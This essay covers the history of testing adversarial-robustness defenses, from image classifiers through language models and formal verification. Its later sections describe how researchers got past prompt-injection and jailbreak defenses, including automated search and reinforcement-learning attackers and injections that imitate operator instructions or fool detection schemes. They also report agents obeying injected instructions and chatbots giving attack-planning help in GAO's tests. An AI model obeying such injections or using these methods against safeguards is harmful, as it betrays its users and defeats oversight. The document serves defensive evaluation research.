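Informed attackers evaded all ten detectors, although two of the ten made attacks on simple images noticeably harder. One detector still caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They found that gradient descent worked poorly because the quantity it was minimizing varied over too wide a range, so they replaced that quantity. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported a partly successful defense.

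### Gradient masking, 2018

Many defenses passed their tests because of gradient masking: the defense removes the gradient signal that the attack follows, but the inputs that cause errors still exist. Suppose a model makes an error once a pixel's brightness reaches 0.60. The pixel starts at 0.58, and the attacker can change it by up to 0.03. Without a defense, the loss gradient points toward higher brightness, so PGD raises the pixel to 0.61 and the model fails.

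Now the designer adds a step that rounds the brightness down to the nearest tenth before the model receives it. Every value from 0.50 up to just below 0.60 becomes 0.5, so small changes around 0.58 have no effect on the loss. The gradient is zero, so PGD leaves the pixel unchanged and the model passes the test. But 0.61 is within the attacker's limits and rounds to 0.6, and the model still fails on it. An attacker can find it by trying nearby values, or by computing the gradient as if the rounding step weren't there.

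In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested all nine defenses from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the model but offered no mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers broke six of those completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and the seventh partially. Testing every defense that met these criteria gives better evidence of how often defenses failed than hand-picked cases would.

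One of the seven, thermometer encoding, worked much like the rounding step. It turned each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Its designers also trained the network on attacks and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30% with an attack that ran the real encoding when classifying an image but used a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient.

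The designers' own results had already shown that their full-access attack was too weak. Attack images computed on a different network had reduced accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access to the defended network had left it at 80%. An attacker with full access can also use images from another network, so the true accuracy against such an attacker could not have been above 67%.

Randomness can mask gradients too. Xie and colleagues had their classifier resize and pad each picture at random, so a gradient computed for one random choice helped little against the next. Under their strongest attack, accuracy was 32.8% on photographs that the classifier had originally labelled correctly. They dismissed an attack covering many more random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random choices and reduced accuracy to zero.

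They also listed symptoms that designers could check for. An attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, because it can replace the whole picture. If it doesn't, the search is faulty. Random guessing should not find adversarial inputs that a gradient attack misses, and allowing larger changes should raise the attack's success rate. These checks are easy to run, but they miss faults that produce none of the listed symptoms.

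### The defense that held, and for which attacks

The two defenses that Athalye and colleagues could not break both used adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks so that it learns to withstand them. The stronger of the two came from Mądry and colleagues, who set out to find the weights *θ* that solve

> min_*θ* average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max_*δ* *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ],

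where *δ* ranges over all the changes the attacker may make. The inner part finds the most damaging change to each training picture, and the outer part finds weights that keep the loss low even so. In practice, the program runs PGD against the current network, adjusts the weights using the pictures that result, and then attacks the adjusted network again.

Goodfellow and colleagues noted that training on adversarial inputs had earlier been impractical because running an optimization for every training picture takes so much computation. Their one-step attack removed most of that computation. But Mądry and colleagues found that when the allowed changes are large, a one-step attack produces such a narrow set of pictures that the network learns only those and gains no resistance to PGD.

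Training on attacks computed in advance has a similar weakness. As the model's weights change, old adversarial inputs stop working and new ones appear that aren't in the stored set. The other surviving defense, by Na and colleagues, trained on a mix of one-step attacks and attacks prepared against an earlier model. Its robust accuracy was about 16% when the attacker could change each pixel by half the usual amount. According to Athalye and colleagues, the method of Mądry and colleagues exceeds 70% at that limit. The two methods also differ in other ways, so when the attacks were computed may not explain the whole gap.

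The network of Mądry and colleagues classified only 45.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under a 20-step PGD attack at the full limit. It was also less accurate on unaltered pictures, classifying 87.3% correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training. But its accuracy under attack hardly fell when later researchers tested it. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% in 2018, and the strongest standard test of 2020 measured 44%.

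Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that their figure would last. For several pictures, they started PGD from 100,000 random points, and the losses it reached were all close together. They conjectured that no attack using gradients would do much better than PGD, though they accepted that isolated, more damaging inputs might exist. Like the claims made for the broken defenses, this was an inference from a finite search. But their search was working properly, since it found many failures, and outsiders who later attacked the same network found few more.

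The protection covers only changes of the kind and size used in training. On handwritten digits, accuracy dropped sharply soon after the attacker exceeded the training limit of 30% of the brightness range. (Some limit is unavoidable, because an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half the range can turn any picture into a uniform grey.) Training against small changes to every pixel also gives only limited protection against attacks that are limited in another way, such as by the total change across the picture. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* described robustness to PGD as robustness to a wide range of attacks "that encompasses all current approaches". That claim was about ways of searching the set *S* and doesn't cover pictures outside it.

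### Thirteen more defenses, 2020

Designers responded to the criticism by testing their defenses with adaptive attacks. Almost none had done so in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen defenses from leading conferences to find out whether this had solved the problem. They chose the defenses to represent a variety of ideas and reported on every one they chose. They got past all thirteen, and the designers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked.

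The k-winners-take-all defense masked gradients on purpose. In each layer of the network, it kept only the largest outputs, a tenth of them in the version tested, and set the rest to zero. A minute change to the picture could change which outputs were kept, so the loss varied erratically and the gradient at any single point was no help to an attacker. With adversarial training added, the designers reported 50.0% robust accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the picture at each step of their attack, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone would have kept it above 40%, so adding the defense made the network less robust, presumably because the masked gradients weakened the attacks it learned from during training.

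In another case, the designers tested their defense with an attack that pursued the wrong objective. *The Odds are Odd* proposed a detector that added noise to a picture and checked how much the network's scores shifted, on the theory that adversarial inputs are less stable than natural ones. It reported catching 71.4% of attacks. The usual PGD attack makes the network abnormally confident in the wrong label, and the detector picked up that abnormality. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each picture until its scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another category, both with and without added noise. The altered pictures fooled the network every time, and the detector caught none of them.

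A third defense, based on a generative model, was so random that it misclassified unaltered digits 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could submit the same picture repeatedly until the defense misclassified it.

None of these attacks needed a new technique. Tramèr and colleagues blamed the designers' tests, especially those that reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defense without adjusting it to the new one. An attack that was adaptive in 2018 had become a standard test by 2020. They concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses.

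### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A month later, Croce and Hein automated as much of the work as they could in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). Their package, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts a picture as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The third looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth tries random changes without using gradients.

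The two PGD versions differ in the loss they increase. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 doesn't change its decisions, but it raises its confidence so close to 100% that the computer rounds the gradient of the usual loss to zero. Croce and Hein's alternative loss divides one difference between scores by another, so the factor of 1,000 cancels out.

They ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that involved no randomness. In all but one case it gave a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported, and in the exception it came within 0.03 percentage points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The results for three CIFAR-10 models, including one that Pang and colleagues published in 2020, show how far the verdict can depend on the choice of attack:

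| Robust accuracy | Mądry and colleagues | Pang and colleagues | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported earlier | 47.0% | 31.4% | 52.4% |
| PGD, usual loss | 44.8% | 89.5% | 40.0% |
| PGD, alternative loss | 44.3% | 0.0% | 32.3% |
| Smallest change | 44.8% | 0.0% | 79.3% |
| Random search | 53.1% | 35.8% | 20.4% |
| All four combined | 44.0% | 0.0% | 18.5% |

For the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues, the three attacks that use gradients agree to within half a percentage point. For the model of Pang and colleagues, two versions of PGD with different losses give accuracies of 89.5% and zero. A gap this large is a sign that at least one of the searches has failed. Even the combined result can be much too high. For k-winners-take-all, AutoAttack left 18.5% accuracy, while the tailored attack of Tramèr and colleagues left almost none. Croce and Hein proposed their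 package as a minimum test for any new defense, which is compatible with the view that a full test needs a person to study the defense.

Later in 2020, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that tests defenses with AutoAttack. They run the test themselves instead of relying on the designers' figures, and have published more than 120 evaluations. They excluded three kinds of defense for which no standard test was reliable: those whose gradients are generally zero, those that use randomness, and those that run an optimization on each input before answering. These exclusions make the leaderboard more trustworthy, but they also leave out defenses that might work.

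The top CIFAR-10 entry in 2021 had a robust accuracy of 66.56%, about 22 points higher than the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' model under AutoAttack. Adversarial training with a larger network and extra training data produced this result. This was progress on one threat model, but an attacker could still make the leading model fail on a third of the pictures by changing each pixel value by no more than 8. The leaderboard stayed open, so later entries could score higher.

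#### Does the standard test become one more fixed test?

AutoAttack is harder to game than a fixed set of altered images because it computes new ones for each model. But its four attacks are public and do not change, so a designer can keep revising a defense until all four fail, even if a different attack would still succeed. This can happen without anyone intending to cheat, if researchers try many ideas and publish those that score well.

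Croce and colleagues anticipated this problem. Their software flags AutoAttack results that look unreliable, they invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, and their leaderboard lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the lowest accuracy anyone has found for it. For the top three entries in 2021, the two figures differed by at most 0.06 points. That is mildly reassuring for adversarially trained models. However, the extra attack on those three was another gradient method, run by the models' own designers, so it was a weak check on whether a very different attack would succeed.

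*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) makes the opposite criticism, that AutoAttack is unrealistically strong at its default setting, because simple detectors spot nearly all the pictures it produces. It also reports that the attack becomes less effective as image resolution rises. The objection has some merit if the goal is to predict real attacks on a system with a detector. But AutoAttack doesn't try to avoid detection, so these detectors were tested only against an attacker unaware of them. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 results give good reason to expect that many would fail against an attacker who knew about them.

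*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes making image classifiers resistant to small pixel changes as a "toy" problem that is still largely unsolved after a decade, and complains that many evaluations still lack rigor. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (May 2026) reached a similar conclusion. Adversarial training still withstands adaptive attacks, but it scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures and does not carry over to other threat models. Mathematical certificates don't depend on a particular attack, but they usually cover only very small changes.

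These researchers had a threat model they could write in one line and an attack that a computer could run in minutes. Researchers testing language models have neither, and when Nasr and colleagues retested twelve language-model defenses in 2025, they found the same pattern of failure.

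## Do the safeguards of language models fail in the same way?

Carlini and Tramèr, who helped retest image classifiers, later joined Nasr and other researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere to retest the defenses of language models. In October 2025, the group reported that it had got past all twelve defenses it tried, with attack success rates above 90% for most. The designers of most of these defenses had reported rates near zero.

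In one respect, designers tested language-model defenses less rigorously than earlier defenses for image classifiers. By 2020, nearly everyone who proposed a defense for image classifiers tested it before publishing with attacks tailored to it. Designers of language-model defenses mostly reused fixed lists of jailbreaks that had worked on older models, or ran a general-purpose attack program without adjusting it to the defense.

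### Three attack programs and 500 people

The attack most similar to PGD in the experiment used gradients. Words can't change by small amounts as pixel values can, so the program calculates which small change would help if one were possible, then picks the real tokens nearest to the result. This method is unreliable, and the researchers used it against only one defense.

A second program used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding what works. In each of five rounds, a language model with no safety training wrote an attack, then received the target's response and a score. The researchers ran 32 of these five-round sessions for each attack and adjusted the attacking model's weights to favor what had scored well. They also gave the attacking model the part of the designers' paper that explained the defense.

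The third program searched without any training. It kept a pool of earlier attempts and gave some of them, with their results, to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote eight new variants at a time. Another model scored the variants from 1 to 10, and promising ones joined the pool. The researchers wanted a graded score so that the program could build on near misses. With only a record of which attempts succeeded, its search would be close to random. They allowed up to 800 queries per scenario.

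More than 500 people also attacked the defenses in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They submitted prompt injections and watched the agent's reasoning and actions. The organizers did not tell them whether a defense was in place.

For jailbreaks, the researchers used harmful requests from HarmBench. For most of the prompt-injection tests, they used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent works with simulated messages, calendars and travel bookings. In each scenario, the user has given the agent a task, and the attacker wants it to do something else, such as emailing a stranger. AgentDojo automatically checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted.

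### Results for each kind of defense

The simplest defenses change only the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it. AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defenses, but the search program succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. A third defense, RPO, uses a protective prompt that a program optimized against earlier jailbreaks. Reinforcement learning defeated it on 98% of harmful requests, and the gradient attack defeated it on 96%.

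The detailed AgentDojo results vary more than these headline figures. For each pair of defense and model, the table gives the success rate of the fixed attack and then the success rate of the search program. MetaSecAlign is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections.

| Added defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 100% | 5% → 96% |
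| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 28% → 99% | 1% → 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 25% → 100% | 4% → 99% |
| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 31% → 94% | 6% → 94% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 1% → 61% | 0% → 64% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 99% | 4% → 95% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 33% → 82% | 4% → 82% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 23% → 95% | 0% → 84% |

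The 1% for Spotlighting comes from pairing it with MetaSecAlign, which already resisted the fixed attack. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered that attack's success rate only from 30% to 28%, so even a test with the fixed attack would have shown that Spotlighting did little there.

GPT-5 Mini is the best example of a misleading static test. The fixed attack never worked on it, with or without an added defense. By the rule of three, no successes in 80 scenarios would put the failure rate for that attack below about 4%. But the search program succeeded against the same model in 47% to 81% of scenarios. The fixed attack was a single template, though, so a longer list of old attacks might have found some of these weaknesses.

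GPT-5 Mini is also the exception to the 95% figure. Spotlighting seems to have helped it, since the search succeeded 47% of the time with the defense and 75% without. The researchers believe a larger budget would close most of this gap. They did not test this, but they may be right, because their search gave quite different results from run to run and they ran it only once per scenario.

#### Training against known attacks

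MetaSecAlign's designers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the search program reached 96%. Their training did slow the attack, since successful searches typically needed 37 queries against MetaSecAlign and 14 against the original Llama. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded every time against two other training-based defenses, StruQ and Circuit Breakers. Many of the successful attacks on these trained models imitated instructions from the system's operator.

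Nasr and colleagues compare these failures with those of image classifiers trained on attacks computed in advance. Mądry and colleagues instead generated new attacks throughout the training of their image classifiers, but this is hard to do for text because strong attacks take much longer to find.

#### Filters

Four of the defenses were separate classifiers that screen text for injections. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, the search program succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against PIGuard. The program had access to each classifier's confidence score, which helped show whether a new wording was closer to evading detection.

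PIGuard was partly successful, but it also disrupted legitimate work. With no attack under way, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its ordinary tasks without the filter and 39% with it. The researchers doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage if its designers adjusted it to let more legitimate material through. Many of the injections that got through looked like routine office notes, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also stop many real notes.

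#### Defenses that depend on a secret

Data Sentinel asks a second model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, it has probably followed instructions in the text, and the system rejects the text. The designers had tried some adaptive attacks and reported that almost none escaped detection. In the retest, the attacker had to switch a model from judging the tone of a text to sorting spam, or the reverse, without being detected. An attacker using reinforcement learning succeeded in every case. Its attack presented the new task as a clarification of the old one, so the detector's model still repeated the key.

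MELON runs the agent twice. In the second run, it replaces the user's request with a harmless one to summarize the material. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction for that action must have come from the material, not the user. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search program succeeded 76% of the time without information about how MELON worked. With that information, it wrote injections that gave different instructions for each run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

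Knowledge of the defense made a bigger difference against the image detector by Grosse and colleagues, which stopped nearly every attack designed without that knowledge but none designed with it. Against MELON, the search program mostly succeeded without any information about the defense, because by chance it found injections that the agent obeyed in the first run but not in the second.

### People against the search program

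The search attack and the competition had 29 combinations of scenario, defense and model in common. At least one person succeeded in each combination, while the search attack succeeded in 20 (69%).

This comparison favors the humans because it matches one run of the program against hundreds of people. Only three participants tried all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. People also put more effort into some combinations than others.

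Nevertheless, the result shows that a failed search is only weak evidence that a system is unbreakable. If all 29 combinations can be broken and the program misses nine, it misses about 31% of breakable systems. It would always fail against an unbreakable one, so by Kaur's reasoning about attack teams, a failed search is only about three times as likely against an unbreakable system as against a breakable one. A reader who initially thought a system 90% likely to be breakable should still think it about 74% likely after one failed search.

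Individual submissions to the competition seldom succeeded. With Spotlighting in place, fewer than 1% of the submissions against GPT-5 Mini worked. But hundreds of people were trying, so that rate alone didn't show that the system was fairly secure.

These rates are also a poor way to compare defenses. The competition offered each scenario with and without the defense, and the organizers published success rates for 30 pairings of a model and a defense. In 17 of the 30, the success rate was higher with the defense than without it, probably because people of different skill attempted the two versions or because participants improved with practice, rather than because the defenses made the models weaker. MELON is the only defense that lowered the rate fairly consistently, in five of six pairings, and participants still recorded 69 successful injections against it.

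### What the experiment can and cannot support

Nasr and colleagues conclude that an empirical evaluation can never prove a defense robust. It can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken", and that result is meaningful only if the evaluators tried hard to break the defense. They also ask designers not to treat the new attacks as a target. A defense built to stop these particular attacks would repeat the original mistake of relying on a fixed test, even though the test would be a better one.

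The researchers chose the twelve defenses for variety, so the results don't show what share of all defenses would fail. The results don't rank the twelve either, because the researchers mostly kept each defense's own benchmark, and these define success differently. Circuit Breakers' 100% is the share of harmful requests that got an answer, while PIGuard's 71% is the share of office scenarios in which an agent obeyed the attacker.

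The search program rarely used much of its generous budget, so the budget's size is not a strong objection to the results. Across the pairings in the table, the program typically needed between 13 and 110 queries when it succeeded, and its success rate mostly leveled off after 100 to 200. The feedback it received is harder to defend as realistic. The program could test injections dozens of times on the same agent, working on the same task, and read each result before settling on a final version. Someone who hides an injection in a web page usually doesn't see how a stranger's agent reacts. They could practice on their own account, but they wouldn't know what the victim would ask the agent to do. The success rates for prompt injection therefore probably overstate how often a single planted text would work in practice. This objection doesn't apply to jailbreaks, because the attacker is the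 user and sees every reply.

Most of the defenses were research projects, and only Google's Model Armor was proprietary. Companies that run chatbots combine several layers of defense, and they can suspend an account that keeps attacking. Nasr and colleagues argue that adding more filters does not solve the problem, and the table gives some support for this. With any of the four filters added to MetaSecAlign, the search program still had a success rate between 64% and 95%. But a large developer uses more than two layers, and no one in the experiment was watching for suspicious accounts.

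The researchers also left out a class of defenses against which most of the selected attacks would have been certain to fail. In a "plan-then-execute" system, the agent decides on its steps before it reads any untrusted material, so an injection can't add a step. This protection comes from the system's design and doesn't depend on the model recognizing an attack. But the agent can't do tasks in which the next step depends on what it reads, such as following instructions in an email from a colleague.

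### Why language is harder than pixels

The researchers who worked on image models could state their goal precisely. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that robustness is less clearly defined for language models, and harder to achieve and measure. Carlini and Tramèr also co-wrote this paper, so it does not show an independent group reaching the same view.

Their argument about definitions starts from the limit on pixel changes. Researchers needed a limit because a large enough change to a picture can change the right answer. If an attacker replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" hasn't been fooled. Capping the change to each pixel was a simple way to ensure that the picture still showed a cat.

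There is no equivalent reason to limit the attacker in jailbreaks, because a model should never explain how to make a nerve agent, whatever the prompt. The allowed set *S* therefore includes any text of any length. It even includes some prompts that nobody would count as attacks, such as a request to repeat a harmful passage the user has already supplied. Researchers have no agreed rule for which of these to leave out, so two groups that both claim to have tested jailbreaks can have searched quite different sets. Some researchers also let the attacker retrain the model. This would have been pointless with image classifiers, because anyone can retrain a classifier to give wrong answers.

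The search is harder because the attacker has no obvious quantity to increase. PGD raises the loss on the correct label, but no formula measures how harmful an answer is. Attack programs often use a substitute, such as the probability that the reply begins by agreeing to help, but a model can agree and then write something useless. The program also has to choose among separate tokens, which makes the optimization so inefficient that Rando and colleagues describe it as close to random search.

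The difficulty of finding the worst prompts hinders defenders as much as attackers. Mądry and colleagues could train their network against nearly the worst pictures in *S* because PGD found them in seconds. Developers of language models can't generate the worst prompts on demand, so they train against attacks that people have already found, add filters, or alter the input at random, and none of these methods gives a measurable guarantee.

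Later evidence supports most of this argument but not all of it. In early 2025, Rando and colleagues wrote that people still found better attacks than programs did. By October, the search program was doing about as well as a good individual, though not as well as a crowd. Success is also easier to define for prompt injection, because whether an agent sent an email is a matter of fact. And the claim in the paper's full title that the field "is not making any progress" is hard to reconcile with AISI's finding that experts needed far longer to find a universal jailbreak in the later of two systems. The paper is more convincing about measurement, because researchers have no equivalent of robust accuracy under PGD, which different groups can compute for the same model and compare.

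### When a program judges the answers

A tester can score an attack on an image classifier by comparing two labels, but scoring a jailbreak requires deciding whether an answer is harmful. With thousands of answers to score, testers usually have another language model judge them. Biroli's comparison with human verdicts showed that such judges can be badly wrong, and Rando and colleagues name several causes. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if it contains nothing dangerous. Judges are also vulnerable to adversarial inputs.

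The effect of these errors depends on how often the model really fails. Let *t* be the true share of harmful answers, *s* the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and *f* the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. The measured rate is

> *m* = *s* × *t* + *f* × (1 − *t*).

Suppose the judge catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If the model truly fails half the time, the measured failure rate is 41%, somewhat too low. If it truly fails once in 1,000 attempts, the measured rate is 2.1%, about twenty times too high, and nearly all the flagged answers are harmless. The judge is therefore least reliable for rare failures, which matter most in the safest models.

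A tester who knew *s* and *f* could solve the equation for *t*, but a defense can change *s*. Suppose 1,000 attacks produce 100 harmful answers and the judge flags 80 of them. The designer then adds a filter that works the same way as the judge and blocks those 80. The judge flags none of the remaining answers, so the designer reports an attack success rate of zero, although 20 harmful answers got through. Rando and colleagues warn that a filter similar to the judge can get a near-perfect score this way without stopping the attacks that the judge misses.

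Attack programs exploit weak scoring as well. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, the goal was to make the model print a certain phrase. The reinforcement-learning program earned a high score by repeating a string many times, which made the model likely to echo it, but this showed nothing about the defense. For this reason, the researchers checked all their attacks by hand. Even AgentDojo's factual checks were sometimes wrong in the competition, and human judges had to settle appeals.

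People can't always judge whether an attack has succeeded either. Rando and colleagues point out that a non-expert can't easily tell whether instructions for building a bomb would work.

### Products that people use

In 2025, Gray Swan and AISI held a public competition to attack agents running on leading models. Zou, Lin and colleagues described it that July in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to inject instructions into 22 agents across 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 attempts, about one in thirty, got an agent to break a rule, for example by disclosing private data or making a forbidden payment. The organizers turned the strongest attacks into a test suite and ran it on 19 models. Nearly all the models performed most of the forbidden behaviors within 10 to 100 queries.

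Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, as Szegedy and colleagues had found with altered images in 2013. Larger and more capable models were not consistently harder to break. The agents worked in simulated settings, so the competition tested real models but not the full set of safeguards around a commercial product.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to that. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini in spring 2026 through the services the public uses. It chose them because they were then the four most used platforms. Experts helped it choose two scenarios, a bomb attack meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two of the platforms to each scenario.

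All four platforms produced information that could help someone carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours. Every time, the safeguards refused a request, removed information or suspended the account, but the testers got around them with common techniques. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), the experts who judged the results included the commander of a big-city bomb squad.

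One company reviewed more than 300 prompts that GAO had sent it. A GAO official recalled in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) that the company classed about a third of the responses as harmless answers, a third as refusals, and a third as attempts to steer the user towards something less dangerous. By the company's count, the safeguards intervened in roughly two-thirds of the exchanges. The testers still succeeded because they needed only enough useful answers to put together one plan.

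GAO ran one test per platform, which is enough to show that someone could defeat each platform's safeguards, but not how often they would succeed. If the testers' approach worked only half the time, they would still succeed in all four tests about once in 16 tries. The results also can't be used to rank the companies, because different platforms faced different scenarios and GAO did not reveal which platform produced which plan. FedScoop reports that Anthropic objected to the comparison between models.

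The tests also didn't measure how much the chatbots added to what a determined person could find without them. The summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* states that the information was not new, but that the platforms combined it into workable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. The claim about time needs a comparison, but nobody in the four tests attempted the same planning without a chatbot.

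GAO published the report in November 2026 and withheld the prompts so that nobody could copy them. By then, all four companies had told GAO that their safeguards had improved since the spring, and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5. Rerunning the withheld prompts would be the most direct way to check those improvements, but outside researchers don't have them. A company that has the prompts could test whether its new safeguards block them, but this would again be a static test, whereas GAO's testers had kept changing their approach until something worked.

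## Can mathematical proof settle what tests cannot?

If a test finds 50 inputs on which a model fails, the model has at least 50 such inputs, but anyone who relies on the model for security needs an upper limit on their number. Goodfellow and Papernot draw this contrast in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* and say that security guarantees require verification, which is an argument that covers a whole range of inputs at once. Researchers have since proved that some image classifiers withstand every attack within a stated set. Others have tried to prove that no defense of a language model can withstand every attack.

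### Exact verification

An exact verifier checks whether any picture in an allowed set *S* changes a network's answer. It translates the network into equations, adds the condition that the answer changes, and looks for a solution in *S*. Any solution is an adversarial input. If the verifier shows that there is no solution, the answer stays the same for every picture in *S*, including those that nobody has tried.

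The units that make up the network make the equations hard to solve. In a common design, each unit, called a ReLU, adds up weighted values from the previous layer. It passes on the total if that is positive (the unit is "on") and otherwise outputs zero ("off"). For any one pattern of on and off units, the network reduces to a linear formula, and a standard algorithm can quickly find any wrong answers. But *n* units have up to 2^*n* patterns, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units.

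Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. No known method solves every problem of this kind in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Some networks can still be verified. The researchers' program, also called Reluplex, considers a unit's on and off cases separately only when the search requires it, and many units never need this. For example, if an input *x* lies between 0 and 1 and a unit computes 2*x* + 1, the unit is always on, so the verifier can drop half of the on/off patterns.

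Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network had 300 ReLUs and only five inputs, which described the positions and movements of two aircraft. They proved properties that no number of simulated encounters could have established. For example, the system always reports no conflict if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does if it is close and on a collision course.

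#### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Most current verifiers start by calculating, layer by layer, bounds on each unit's value that are guaranteed to hold for every input in *S*. If the correct label scores highest even in the worst combination of final values, the proof is complete. The bounds are often too loose, however. Suppose a unit subtracts two values that both equal *x*, where *x* lies between 0 and 1. The difference is always zero, but a program that tracks only each value's range gets a range of −1 to 1. When the bounds are too loose for a proof, the verifier splits the problem, for example into one case with a certain unit on and another with it off, and calculates tighter bounds for each.

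An annual competition measures progress in proving properties of neural networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), lists 16 main sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), lists 24 and reports that the winning program settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main problems, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, which its developers wrote in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, settled 3,108. Some of the collision-avoidance problems originally took days to solve, but in 2026 each had a limit of about two minutes.

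The organizers and participants chose problems that suit verifiers, so the 94% success rate does not show that verification is nearly solved. Almost a third of the problems involve two networks, each with a single hidden layer of 128 units. These problems are also the closest the competition came to chatbots. A language model turns a sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and one of the small networks then decides, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The verifier checks every point in a box around the numbers for one sentence and its known rewordings. A new rewording could fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers.

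The competition's picture-classifying transformers shared their basic design with language models, but had two or three layers and labelled only about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The verifier had to rule out errors when each pixel value changed by at most 1 on the scale of 0 to 255. In another set of problems, a camera moved by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

Networks that are easy to verify also tend to be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 classifier trained for verification that classified 57.2% of unaltered pictures correctly. A verifier could prove it robust on 35.5% of pictures at the usual limit of 8. The best classifier on the RobustBench leaderboard in 2021 resisted AutoAttack on 66.6% of pictures at the same limit. A better attack could lower that 66.6%, but no attack within the limit can lower the proven 35.5%.

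A proof of robustness depends on the verifier being correct. In a competition between verifiers, one entrant gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample, and even the winner gave one. Many verifiers also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the computer running the network rounds numbers, which can change which label the network gives to an input near the boundary between two labels. The organizers hope to eventually require verifiers to output proofs that another program can check.

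### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids analyzing the network's internals. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier, called the base classifier, and define a new one that gives whichever label the base classifier most often assigns to noisy copies of the picture. The noise is Gaussian, which means that it shifts each pixel value by a random amount from a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. To certify the answer for a picture *x*, a program does the following:

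1. It classifies 100 noisy copies of *x* and takes the most common label as its candidate.
2. It classifies 100,000 new noisy copies and counts how many get that label.
3. From the count, it calculates a lower bound *p_A* on the true probability of the label, with 99.9% confidence. It uses 1 − *p_A* as an upper bound *p_B* on the probability of any other label.
4. If *p_A* is above one half, it returns the label and a certified radius. Otherwise it abstains.

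The radius is

> *R* = (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p_A*) − Φ⁻¹(*p_B*)),

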